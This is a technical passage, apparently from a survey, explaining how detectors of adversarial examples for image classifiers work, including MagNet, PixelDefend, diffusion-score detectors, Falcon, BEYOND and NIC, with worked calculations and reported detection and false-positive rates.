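Meng and Chen varied the confidence setting of the L2 version of CW to compare MagNet's reformer with its detectors. The reformer repaired most low-confidence examples, which lie close to clean images. High-confidence examples need larger changes, which the reformer couldn't undo but the detectors caught. At intermediate confidence, both parts were weaker, but together they still detected or repaired more than 80% of the attacks. A defender who used only the detectors would therefore lose most protection against the subtlest attacks.

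The reformer also affects clean images. MagNet lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.8 percentage points. If the detectors stayed within their false-positive limits on the test images, false positives caused at most 2.5 points of this loss, and the reformer caused the rest by changing correctly labelled images so that the classifier mislabelled them.

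### PixelDefend: turning likelihood into a false-positive rate

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, estimate how probable an image is with PixelCNN, a generative model that they train on clean images. PixelCNN goes through the image row by row and gives a probability for each pixel value, based on the values before it. The image's likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

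p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its likelihood is a product of 3,072 factors. If an attack lowered every factor by 1%, the likelihood would become about 26 trillion times smaller. This makes the likelihood very sensitive to faint noise spread across the picture.

A likelihood means little by itself, so Song and colleagues compare it with the likelihoods of N training images. Let T be the number of training images whose likelihood is no higher than the input's. The p-value is

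p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If T, the number of them that are no more likely than the input, is 499, the p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. For a clean input from the same source as the training images, every value of T from 0 to 50,000 should be equally common. Inputs with a p-value of at most 0.05 are those with T below 2,500. Flagging them covers 2,500 of the 50,001 possible values, so the FPR is about 5%. The number of comparison images limits how low the FPR can go. With only 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

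The calculation assumes that PixelCNN gives new clean images likelihoods similar to those of its training images. A model that had partly memorised its training set would give new images lower likelihoods, so more than 5% of them would fall below the threshold. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test images were almost evenly spread, as they should be if the assumption holds. A defender could avoid the problem by ranking inputs against clean images that PixelCNN had not trained on. The paper's detection curves measure false positives on the training images themselves, so they would not show this error.

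The p-values separated clean images from FGSM and BIM examples especially well, and from DeepFool and CW examples less clearly. They were also low for images with random noise of up to 8 brightness levels per value, even though the classifier labelled 87% of those images correctly. As with *Feature-Filter*, harmless noise could therefore cause false positives.

PixelDefend can also repair an image by going through the pixels in order and replacing each value with the most likely one under PixelCNN, within a fixed distance of the original. After repair, DeepFool and CW examples could barely be distinguished from clean images by their p-values. As with MagNet, repair lowers accuracy on clean images, which fell from 92% to about 85% for one classifier on CIFAR-10. Repair also fails against a stronger attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used to cut accuracy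 to 9% with the repair step in place.

### Diffusion models and the expected perturbation score

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove random noise of many strengths. At each strength, the model estimates the gradient of the log-likelihood, which describes how to change each pixel to make the image more probable. Papers call this gradient the "score", which is easy to confuse with a detector's score. The gradient tends to be longer for adversarial images than for clean ones, so its length can serve as a detector's score.

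This works only at suitable noise levels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, measured it on CIFAR-10 against an L2 version of FGSM. At step 5 of 1,000 the length gave an AUC of 0.99, but at step 50 it gave 0.76 and at step 200 only 0.56. They therefore add noise of several strengths to the image and average the gradients:

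S(x) = average of ∇ log pₜ(x) over noise steps t up to T

Here pₜ is the distribution of images after t steps of noise. T was 20 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. The average S(x), called the expected perturbation score (EPS), has one value for each pixel value in the image.

Their simpler detector, EPS-N, uses the length of S(x) as its score. This ignores the direction of S(x), so their main detector, EPS-AD, compares the whole list of values with those of n clean images:

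score(x) = constant − (2/n) × Σ k(S(xᵢ), S(x))

The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two lists are. It is 1 for identical lists and gets smaller the more they differ, so an image unlike the clean ones gets a high score.

Zhang and colleagues trained EPS-AD's kernel on clean images and 20,000 FGSM examples with a perturbation budget of 1/255, so the method is not unsupervised. EPS-N has no such training. The table gives AUCs on ImageNet.

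| Attack | EPS-N, budget 4/255 | EPS-AD, budget 4/255 | EPS-N, budget 1/255 | EPS-AD, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.694 | 0.998 |
| PGD | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| BIM | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.985 |
| CW | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.617 | 0.955 |
| BIM, L2 version | 0.717 | 1.000 | 0.546 | 0.993 |

At the smaller budget, EPS-N is not much better than guessing. The trained kernel closes most of the gap, but it also needs the diffusion model. When Zhang and colleagues trained a kernel on raw images instead of gradients, its AUC was only about 0.71, even at a budget of 4/255.

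Zhang and colleagues report AUCs but no detection rates at a fixed FPR. Some of the AUCs are high enough to work out the detection rate at a 5% FPR. Each AUC is calculated from 500 adversarial and 500 clean images, which make 250,000 pairs. If an AUC rounds to 1.0000, at most 12 of those pairs are in the wrong order. A threshold that flagged 25 of the clean images, an FPR of 5%, would therefore have caught all 500 attacks, because missing even one would put at least 25 pairs in the wrong order.

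EPS-AD's AUC of 0.955 for CW at the smaller budget is much weaker evidence of a high detection rate at low FPRs. A detector that caught only 10% of attacks at every FPR up to 5%, and all of them at higher FPRs, would have an AUC of 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.955. EPS-AD's actual rate was probably far higher, since feature squeezing, with a similar AUC, caught 85%.

The main practical drawback is speed. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, EPS-AD took 0.043 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.37 seconds per ImageNet image. The other detectors in the comparison, which use the classifier's internal features, took at most 0.07 seconds on ImageNet. Shrinking the images to 128×128 cut EPS-AD's time to 0.78 seconds, and its AUC against the L2 version of FGSM stayed at 0.999. At full size, using 20 noise steps instead of 50 cut the time to about one second and gave an AUC of 0.992.

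*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) tested EPS-AD on a 100-class version of ImageNet and also found that it did well against static attackers. However, *USAD* warns that diffusion-based detectors like this one are vulnerable to informed attacks that also use a diffusion model.

### Diffusion and distance tests in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work uses the same measurements to repair images. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) addresses the damage that repair does to clean images, a problem MagNet and PixelDefend share. It uses the length of the averaged gradient to decide how much noise to add to each image before a diffusion model cleans it. In one test that used the gradient at a single noise level instead of the average, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images still rose from 89.7% to 92.8% with one purifier, while accuracy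 under an informed attack changed little, from 48.0% to 47.2%. *FlowPure* (2025) cleans images with a related type of generative model and presents its detection results as preliminary.

*MDD* (2025) applies the idea to speaker verification, in which a system scores how well a recording matches a person's voice. A diffusion model cleans the recording, the system scores both versions, and the detector flags the recording if the absolute difference d between the scores exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the defender computes d for a set of clean recordings and picks the lowest value that keeps the false-positive rate within a target. With 1,000 recordings and a target of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-largest d, assuming no ties, because exactly ten recordings exceed it.

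Like EPS-AD, *USAD* measures how far inputs are from clean data, but it does so without a denoiser. It tests inputs in batches, comparing how widely the classifier's internal features spread in each batch and in a clean reference set. It also adds random noise to the inputs and compares how the features respond. To set the threshold, it repeatedly pools the batch with the reference set and splits the pool at random, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

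Earlier batch tests compared average features and needed many inputs. One of them detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but 59% of batches of 20. *USAD* detected nearly all batches of 10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The false-alarm rate here is the share of clean batches that the test flags, and a flag does not show which inputs in the batch are adversarial. The test can also flag a batch of harmless images that differ from the reference set.

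### What denoisers miss

Every denoiser makes some error on clean images, which can mask the effect of a small attack. Suppose an autoencoder's typical error is 0.02 per pixel value. Over 3,072 values, its L2 reconstruction error is 0.02 × √3072 ≈ 1.11. If the autoencoder removes the attacker's changes completely, and they are unrelated to its usual errors, the new error is √(1.11² + d²), where d is the L2 distance between the original and the attacked image. Xu and colleagues measured a distance of 0.29 for the L2 version of CW on CIFAR-10, which would raise the error by only 3%. FGSM, with a distance of 0.86, would raise it by 27%.

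MagNet's results fit this pattern. It did better against the L2 version of BIM at a budget of 0.50 than at 0.25, even though more of the weaker attacks had already failed without MagNet. It did best against FGSM, whereas feature squeezing caught only about a fifth of FGSM examples on CIFAR-10. The FGSM budgets differed, but the contrast suggests that the two methods miss different kinds of attacks.

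Large changes to a few pixels cause a different problem. Against the L0 version of CW, MagNet had one of its lowest scores on CIFAR-10, 77.5%, and its lowest on MNIST, 92.0%. One likely reason on CIFAR-10 is that the autoencoder had trained on faint noise spread over the whole picture, so it had not learned to remove isolated bright or dark pixels. The detector there also used the L1 norm, which gives a few large errors less weight than L2 does. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that MagNet is also less effective against EAD, an attack that limits the sum of all changes, which tends to concentrate them in fewer pixels.

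A single threshold is less useful when the images vary. A picture of gravel is harder to reconstruct than one of a clear sky, and the threshold has to be high enough to accept most clean pictures of gravel. The reconstruction error of an attacked sky picture can then be well below the threshold. PixelDefend's ranks have the same problem. If an attack moves an image from rank 40,000 to rank 10,000 out of 50,000, its likelihood has dropped sharply, but its p-value is still 0.2, so the detector accepts it.

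The original tests of MagNet and PixelDefend used images no larger than 32×32 pixels. EPS-N had AUCs of at least 0.988 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255, but as low as 0.717 on ImageNet, although the tests on the two datasets also used different classifiers and diffusion models. Larger images also take longer to process. PixelDefend repaired 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels, so repairing it at the same speed per pixel would take about 14 seconds.

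## Testing whether a prediction survives noise and transformations

Feature squeezing tests whether a prediction stays the same when detail is removed from the image. The detectors below use other harmless alterations, such as adding faint noise, mirroring the image or cropping its edges. Some measure changes in the classifier's response that are much subtler than a change of label. The detectors assume that clean images keep their label, while many adversarial examples lose theirs because they lie close to a decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to another.

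### Which noise levels separate the two

Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and labels it "cat" below 5 and "dog" above 5. A clean cat input has the value 2. An attacker changes a copy of it to 5.5, just across the boundary. The detector then shifts each input by a fixed amount, up or down at random.

| Size of the shift | Clean input at 2 | Adversarial input at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
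| 0.2 | stays "cat" | stays "dog" |
| 1 | stays "cat" | becomes "cat" half the time |
| 4 | becomes "dog" half the time | becomes "cat" half the time |

Any shift between 0.5 and 3 can change the adversarial input's label without changing the clean input's. Smaller shifts miss the attack, and larger ones cause false positives. Even a shift in this range catches the attack only half the time, so a detector that relies on random noise may need several tries.

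Real images have a similar window of noise strengths. *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, NDSS 2026) shows a picture of a soccer ball whose label an attack had changed to "golf". Noise at a strength of 0.1 changed the attacked picture's label to "spotlight", while the clean picture kept its label up to a strength of 2.4. A detector can use the change in label to flag the attacked picture, even though "spotlight" is also wrong.

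An image can change in thousands of directions, compared with two on the number line. DeepFool changed the labels of CIFAR-10 images by moving them an average L2 distance of only 0.24. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value has an L2 length of about 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, more than twice as much. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so it typically moves the image only 0.01 in the direction DeepFool would choose. A clean image can therefore be very close to a boundary and still keep its label under random noise.

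This makes "close to the boundary" ambiguous, and two measurements seem to contradict each other. Shen and colleagues searched along 1,000 random directions from each image and found that the clean image was farther from a boundary than its adversarial copy in 95% to 96% of pairs. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) used DeepFool to find the shortest route to a boundary and found that adversarial examples were slightly farther away, at 0.37 on average against 0.27 for clean images. The attack in that paper, PGD, crossed the boundary 43% of the way along its path on average and then kept going.

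Both results can hold at once, although the classifiers and attacks differed. Roth and colleagues found that an adversarial example sits in a narrow cone of the wrong class, surrounded in most directions by the right one. Random noise tends to push it sideways out of the cone, even when it is farther from the nearest class boundary than a clean image is. These detectors therefore depend on what happens in random directions, and a detector that measured only the shortest distance to a boundary would fail on such examples.

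### Measuring which class gains from noise

Checking only whether noise changes the predicted label misses information when noise weakens a wrong prediction without overturning it. Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the probability of an adversarial example's true class faster than that of any other competing class, but on average the true class never became the most probable. They therefore look for a characteristic shift in the classifier's logits, its raw outputs before softmax.

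Let y be the predicted class, z another class, and f the raw outputs. The log-odds of z against y are f_z(x) − f_y(x), which is negative because y is ahead. The test adds random noise η many times and averages the change:

shift(z) = average of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

Some classes gain on each other under noise even in clean images, so the test compares the shift with its mean μ and standard deviation s for that pair of classes in clean training images:

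score(z) = (shift(z) − μ) / s

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog" with a raw output of 12, compared with 9 for "cat". The log-odds of "cat" against "dog" are −3. Noise raises them to −1.8 on average, a shift of 1.2. If clean dog pictures have a mean shift of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the score is (1.2 − 0.2) / 0.25 = 4. The label is still "dog", but the score is far outside the normal range, and the shift toward "cat" suggests that "cat" is the true class.

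Each pair of classes has its own threshold, and the detector flags an image if the score for any class z exceeds the threshold for its pair. With ten classes, each of the nine comparisons can raise a false alarm, so if each flags 1% of clean images, the FPR could be close to 9%. ImageNet's 1,000 classes require 999 comparisons per image and form 999,000 pairs. The reported FPRs were still only 0.2% to 1.4% for three CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.3% to 1.9% for five ImageNet classifiers. The detector caught 94% to 99% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and more than 99% on ImageNet.

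At least some settings of Roth and colleagues' test seem to depend on attack data, although they describe the test as independent of the attack. On CIFAR-10, its FPR was 4.8% in the experiment with the L2 version of CW and 0.8% in the one with PGD, for what appears to be the same classifier. An unsupervised detector should have the same FPR in both. Roth and colleagues also write that they calibrated the method on L-infinity attacks and could probably do better against CW by calibrating on L2 attacks. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), later work used a purpose-built attack to expose flaws in the test.

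### Falcon: shaping the noise to the image

Ordinary random noise covers the whole picture, including the parts the classifier needs. Shen and colleagues show an image of a soccer ball whose label changes to "spotlight" under Gaussian noise but stays "soccer" when equally strong noise avoids the region that matters most for the label. Their detector, Falcon, therefore makes a separate noise pattern for each image. It is meant for a third party that checks inputs to a commercial image-recognition service, so it needs only the labels and confidence scores the service returns for the original image and one noisy copy.

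Falcon gets its noise from a denoiser, an autoencoder trained only on clean images. The noise is the residual, the difference between the image and its reconstruction. In clean images, the residual is mostly fine edges and texture, which usually matter less for the label than the main shapes do. In adversarial images, it also contains part of the attacker's pattern. MagNet uses the size of such a residual as a score, whereas Falcon multiplies the residual by an intensity σ, adds it to the image and checks the classifier's response.

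Shen and colleagues do not say which image they subtract from the other. If they subtract the input from the reconstruction, an intensity of 1 produces the reconstruction, and a higher intensity changes the input further in the same direction. If they subtract the reconstruction from the input, Falcon exaggerates the detail that the denoiser would have removed.

A small third network looks at the residual n and chooses σ. It also trains on clean images only, by minimising

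L = 1/σ + 0.1 × ‖xₙ − x‖₂

where x is the image and xₙ its noisy copy. The first term rewards strong noise, which is more likely to disturb an attack. The second penalises large changes, which could alter a clean image's label. Because xₙ − x is simply σ times n, the loss equals 1/σ + 0.1σ‖n‖, and a little calculus puts its minimum at

σ = √(10/‖n‖)

A residual of length 10 should get an intensity of 1, and one of length 2.5 an intensity of 2. A perfectly trained network would therefore only measure the residual's length. The loss doesn't use labels, so training never checks whether the noise changes the predictions on clean images. Shen and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 to balance the sizes of the two terms, but it also has to keep the noise in the right range for every image.

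Their tests of variants on ImageNet suggest that the pattern of the noise matters more than its intensity. At a 5% FPR, against an attack built for commercial services, plain Gaussian noise caught 51% of adversarial examples. The residual caught 85% at a fixed intensity of 1 and 90% at the learned intensity. Fixed intensities of 0.5 and 2 did worse, at 77% and 75%, as expected if either too little or too much noise weakens detection.

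Falcon then compares the classifier's confidence scores before and after adding the noise:

score = Flag + (1 − Cos)

Flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Cos is the cosine similarity between the two lists of confidence scores, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they have no class in common. The score therefore runs from 0 to 2. These probabilities are invented:

| Input | Before noise (cat, dog, truck) | After noise | Flag | 1 − Cos | Score |
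|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Barely misclassified example | 0.49, 0.51, 0.00 | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidently misclassified example | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The two parts complement each other. In one comparison, Flag alone had an AUC of 0.85 against PGD and 0.94 against CW, the cosine part alone had 1.00 and 0.89, and the two together had 0.99 and 0.96.

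### Falcon's threshold and its 5% false-positive rate

Shen and colleagues give a fixed threshold of 0.5, halfway between the scores near 0 that they expect from clean images and the score of 1 that an image gets whenever its label changes. At this threshold, Falcon flags every image whose label changes and almost nothing else. If the classifier starts out nearly certain and its top class stays the same, its confidence has to fall below 25% before 1 − Cos can exceed 0.5. The confident example in the table loses 43 percentage points of confidence and is still not flagged.

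Yet in their main results, Shen and colleagues report an FPR of exactly 5.00% on four datasets, which a fixed threshold would not produce. They say they fixed the FPR at 5% when reporting detection rates, so they must have set a separate threshold for each dataset. The threshold of 0.5 is best read as a suggestion for deployment, and they do not report the FPR it would give on each dataset.

The ImageNet figures are harder to reconcile. A version of Falcon that used only labels flagged 5.28% of clean images. Every image whose label changes scores at least 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would also flag at least 5.28%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 5.00% requires a threshold of 1 or more, which leaves some clean images with changed labels unflagged. But an image that keeps its label cannot score above 1, so at 5.00% Falcon should detect no more attacks than the label-only version.

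| ImageNet test | FPR | Detection rate, commercial-service attack | Detection rate, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 5.28% | 87.25% | 88.70% |
| Full score | 5.00% | 90.02% | 93.82% |

The full score did better against both attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard package of four. These rows cannot come from the same noise applied to the same images. Perhaps Shen and colleagues retrained the networks for each row or drew different clean images. The discrepancy is only three to five percentage points, but the rates are therefore not accurate to the two decimals reported. Operators would do better to set the threshold from the scores of their own clean images than to adopt 0.5.

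### BEYOND: comparing an image with fifty altered copies

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses harmless changes other than noise. Its detector, BEYOND, makes 50 altered copies of each image by mirroring, cropping, shifting the colours and converting to greyscale. The 50 alterations are always the same, so the result doesn't depend on chance. BEYOND passes the copies through a second model instead of the deployed classifier.

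The second model is self-supervised: it learned, without labels, to give similar internal representations to different versions of the same picture. He and colleagues add a layer that turns these representations into class labels. BEYOND then makes two counts:

- how many of the 50 copies get the label that the deployed classifier gave the original image;
- how many have a representation whose cosine similarity to the original's is above a cutoff.

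It flags the image if either count is too low. He and colleagues set both thresholds on clean images, aiming for an FPR of 5%. As with multiple squeezers, false positives from the two checks can add up, so each check must flag fewer clean images unless both flag the same ones. The published pseudocode reverses one comparison. It counts the copies with low similarity and selects images with few of them, so it would flag the most stable images, contrary to the method's stated aim.

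The similarity check works when altering an input weakens the attack on it. Suppose the attack moves the original's representation by a distance a and the altered copy's by b. If the two representations were nearly the same before the attack, they are now at least about a − b apart. That gap is large when b is much smaller than a, but an attack that survives the alteration at full strength may leave no gap.

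An earlier version of *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a condition for choosing alterations. When a model goes from full certainty in one class to an even split between two, its class probabilities move an L2 distance of √2/2, or about 0.71. An alteration should therefore leave the second model so insensitive that an attack within the budget cannot shift its output by more than that distance. By this standard, colour changes and rotation worked best. The 2024 version does not list rotation among its alterations, which are based on the second model's training.

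The label check can produce false positives of its own because the two models it compares sometimes disagree about clean images. On ImageNet, the classifier was right on 80.86% of clean images and the second model on 68.30%, so they must disagree on at least 12.56% of images before any alteration. A rule that required most copies to match the classifier's label would probably flag far more than 5% of clean photographs. The threshold has to be loose enough to accept most of these disagreements, which also helps some attacks evade detection. This problem may be much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the two models' accuracies differ by less than one percentage point.

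The 2022 version reports these detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate, against static attackers with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| CW | 91.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 90.9% | 84.3% |

The models' disagreement does not fully explain these results. It would suggest lower rates on ImageNet than on the smaller datasets, which is true of three of the four rates but not the one for PGD. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy gap is more than nine points, yet BEYOND did about as well as on CIFAR-10.

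He and colleagues also varied the number of copies from 5 to 80 and found little improvement beyond 50. Each image still requires 51 passes through the second model, while Falcon needs only two passes through the classifier.

### ShuffleDetect: rearranging the picture

*ShuffleDetect* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2023) alters the image more drastically by cutting it into patches and shuffling them, then checks whether the classifier's label changes. Shuffling leaves nearly every small detail intact but breaks up the attacker's pattern. A classifier that recognises animals by their fur may still give a clean picture the same label, but one that relies on overall shape is more likely to change it. Choosing the patches therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the strength of noise.

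*ShuffleDetect* defines the false-positive rate as the share of "ancestors" that are flagged, where ancestors are the clean images from which the adversarial ones were made. Attacks usually start from images that the classifier labels correctly. If these attacks did too, the measured rate excludes clean images that the classifier mislabels. Detectors tend to flag such images, so the rate would be higher in ordinary use.

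### When adversarial examples are too stable

All these tests look for predictions that change too easily. An attacker with a large perturbation budget can push an image so far past the boundary that neither noise nor cropping returns it to the correct class. On the number line, a copy moved to 12 would be 7 away from the boundary, while the clean cat at 2 is 3 away. As noise increased, the clean image's label would change before the adversarial copy's. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the adversarial example would also flag many clean images, because they score higher than it does.

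Attacks on real images produce this reversal too. Shen and colleagues pasted visible adversarial patches onto 3,000 ImageNet photographs, covering 6% to 10% of each. For some photographs, the patched version tolerated at least as much of Falcon's noise as the clean one, so no noise strength could separate the two. An attacker can also aim for stability by averaging over many noisy copies while building the example.

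*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds a second test, which looks for inputs that are too stable. A clean photograph keeps its label under random noise, but a carefully chosen change can easily alter that label. An adversarial example deep inside the wrong class is stable under both. The detector therefore attacks each input and counts the steps needed to change its label.

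| Input | Response to random noise | Steps needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | small | few |
| Adversarial example near the boundary | large | few |
| Adversarial example deep in the wrong class | small | many |

The noise test uses the same score as feature squeezing, with Gaussian noise in place of a squeezer. For the other test, the detector runs PGD on the input twice, once toward a particular other class and once toward any class but the predicted one, and counts the steps in each run. It flags the input if the noise score or either step count exceeds its threshold.

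Yu and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an attack that tried to fool the classifier while keeping its output stable under noise. After about 100 attack steps, the adversarial images' noise scores began to overlap with those of clean images. Around then, the adversarial images also began to need more steps to reach another class, because the attack was moving them away from the boundary. After 400 attack steps, the middle ranges of these step counts for clean and adversarial images hardly overlapped.

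Stability can defeat a detector even when the attacker is not trying to evade it. Yu and colleagues also tested static attackers on ImageNet, at an FPR of 5%:

| Attack and L-infinity budget | Feature squeezing | Combined tests |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.03 | 66.9% | 97.6% |
| CW, 0.03 | 30.4% | 98.1% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 57.2% | 89.6% |
| CW, 0.1 | 1.4% | 57.0% |

Against CW at the larger budget, feature squeezing caught fewer attacks than randomly flagging 5% of images would. This version of CW keeps increasing the wrong class's lead over the others, which moves the image far into that class. In a separate timing test, reaching a chosen class took 0.40 seconds from a clean image, 1.06 seconds from a PGD example and 3.46 seconds from a CW example. The combined tests missed 43% of the CW examples, although a budget of 0.1 often leaves visible distortion, which makes these attacks easier for a person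 to notice than most.

The second test is slow, mainly on clean images. Its three measurements took about 5 seconds for a clean ImageNet photograph, including 4.5 seconds for the attack that accepts any class. Yu and colleagues had to set a high step limit for this attack to avoid false positives, because the number of steps varies widely between clean images. They acknowledge that the FPR remained relatively high for the same reason, and their main experiments use FPRs of 10% and 20%. The test also needs the classifier's gradients, which a commercial service would not normally provide.

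Both assumptions about clean images also have to hold. Yu et al.'s ImageNet classifier tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but their CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only 0.01. Small images have fewer directions in which a boundary could be near, so clean CIFAR-10 images tend to need more steps. Yu et al. advise against using the detector where these assumptions fail. He et al. later tested it on CIFAR-10 and measured AUCs of 0.59 against PGD and 0.54 against AutoAttack, close to guessing. On ImageNet, its AUC against PGD was 0.86.

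## Checking invariants inside the network

The detectors described so far mostly alter an input and measure how the classifier's answer changes, so they struggle when a wrong answer is stable. Another family of detectors leaves the input unchanged and examines how the classifier reached its answer. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. An altered cat picture may get the same final output as a real dog picture, but its activations in earlier layers can still be unlike those of any clean dog picture. A layer invariant is a regularity in these activations on clean inputs. The detector learns it from clean data and flags inputs that break it.

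### NIC's analogy with software checks

In a computer program, an invariant is a condition that holds whenever the program runs correctly. *NIC*, a paper by Ma, Liu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2019, gives the example of a short program that computes Fibonacci numbers. One check stops the program if its input is negative, which guards against corrupted data. Another stops it if a call to the function comes from anywhere other than two particular lines. This guards against control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker diverts a program to code of the attacker's choosing.

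NIC (Neural-network Invariant Checking) makes both kinds of check on a classifier. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so a neuron counts as active when its activation is above zero. The provenance channel, as Ma and colleagues call it, is the pattern of which active neurons in one layer activate which neurons in the next, and it corresponds to the program's path. The value channel consists of the sizes of the activations, which correspond to the program's data. Nobody can write down exact conditions for either channel, so NIC learns them as probability distributions.

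The slides for Ma and colleagues' conference talk illustrate the two channels with a network that classifies handwritten digits and has two layers of four neurons each.

| Input | Layer 1 activations | Layer 2 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean "1" | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Clean "0" | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Adversarial example, abnormal values | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |
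| Adversarial example, abnormal provenance | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

In the third row, every neuron is weakly active, which happens for neither clean digit, so a check on either layer alone would catch it. The last row is harder to catch because its first layer looks like a normal "1" and its second like a normal "0". Only a check on both layers together would detect the mismatch.

### How NIC learns what is normal

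NIC relies on one-class classifiers, which train on examples of a single class and estimate whether a new input belongs to it. Here the class is "clean". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run clean training images through the network, record the activations, and fit a one-class classifier to each layer.
2. Attach a new softmax output to each layer, with the same labels as the original network. Train only this new part and leave the earlier weights alone. The result, which Ma and colleagues call a derived model, predicts the image's class from the features available at that layer.
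3. For each pair of consecutive layers, join the two lists of predicted probabilities and fit a one-class classifier to the joined list.
4. Give the outputs of all these classifiers to a final one-class classifier, which accepts or flags the input.

In symbols, let f₁, f₂ and so on be the network's layers. The derived model for layer l is

D_l(x) = softmax(f_l(… f₂(f₁(x))))

where the softmax includes its own trained weights. The value check for layer l sees the activations f_l(… f₁(x)), and the provenance check for layers l and l + 1 sees the list [D_l(x), D_{l+1}(x)]. A network with 20 such layers therefore has 20 value checks and 19 provenance checks.

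The derived models save space. One layer in the tests had 802,816 neurons, so a provenance check on the raw activations of two such layers would have to learn a distribution over 1.6 million numbers. With derived models, it needs only 20 numbers for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 2,000 for ImageNet's thousand. However, this discards information about which neurons activated which, and leaves only how the predicted class changes from one layer to the next.

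The one-class classifiers are support vector machines (SVMs), which draw a boundary around the clean training data. The boundary has to be tight enough to exclude attacks, so some clean inputs also fall outside it. NIC uses a radial basis function kernel, which lets the boundary curve closely around separate clusters. On MNIST, this version detected 100% of FGSM examples, compared with 22% for a straight boundary and 14% for a rule based on the five nearest neighbours. Ma and colleagues give no false-positive rates for that comparison, so the curved boundary may also have flagged more clean digits than the other two methods.

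No adversarial examples enter the training. The kernel comparison did use attacks, although Ma and colleagues also had general reasons for their choice.

### The bird, the bat and the dog

Suppose a network distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. An early layer detects beaks, wings, teeth, feathers, fur, tails and claws. The next layer combines them into "four legs" and "two wings".

The early layer's derived model learns to associate beak, feathers and claws with birds; wings, teeth and fur with bats; and teeth, fur, claws and tail with dogs. The later layer's model recognizes dogs by their four legs but can't easily tell birds from bats, because both have two wings. Clean pictures therefore produce pairs of predictions such as (bat, bat), (dog, dog) and sometimes (bat, bird), but almost never (dog, bird).

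Now an attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the network labels it a bird. If the early layer still finds teeth, fur and a tail, the derived models might return these invented probabilities:

| | Bird | Bat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Next layer | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The provenance check uses all six numbers, and no clean picture has similar ones. But if the attacker starts with a bat and aims for "bird", the pair is (bat, bird), which is normal. The provenance check would probably miss this attack, so the value checks or other pairs of layers would have to detect it. Attacks that move an image between classes the network already confuses should be the hardest for provenance checks to detect.

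Ma and colleagues found the same kind of jump in a face-recognition network with 2,622 possible names. In this Trojan attack, the attacker alters the network as well as the photograph, so that the network labels any photograph that carries a small patch as "A.J. Buckley". For a patched photograph of the actor Mark Pellegrino, the model derived from one layer still gave "Mark Pellegrino" a probability of 0.87, but the model derived from the next layer gave "A.J. Buckley" a probability of 0.93.

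### NIC's detection rates and false positives

Ma and colleagues simulated static attackers, making 100 adversarial examples per attack for each classifier with the settings from the feature-squeezing tests. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and the three versions of CW, except that the team did not use DeepFool on MNIST or JSMA on ImageNet.

| Dataset and classifier | FPR | Extra running time | Lowest detection rate for any attack |
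|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Cleverhans | 2.5% | 4% | 100% |
| MNIST, Cleverhans 2 | 3.8% | 3% | 100% |
| MNIST, Carlini | 3.7% | 4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini | 4.2% | 9% | 91% (DeepFool) |
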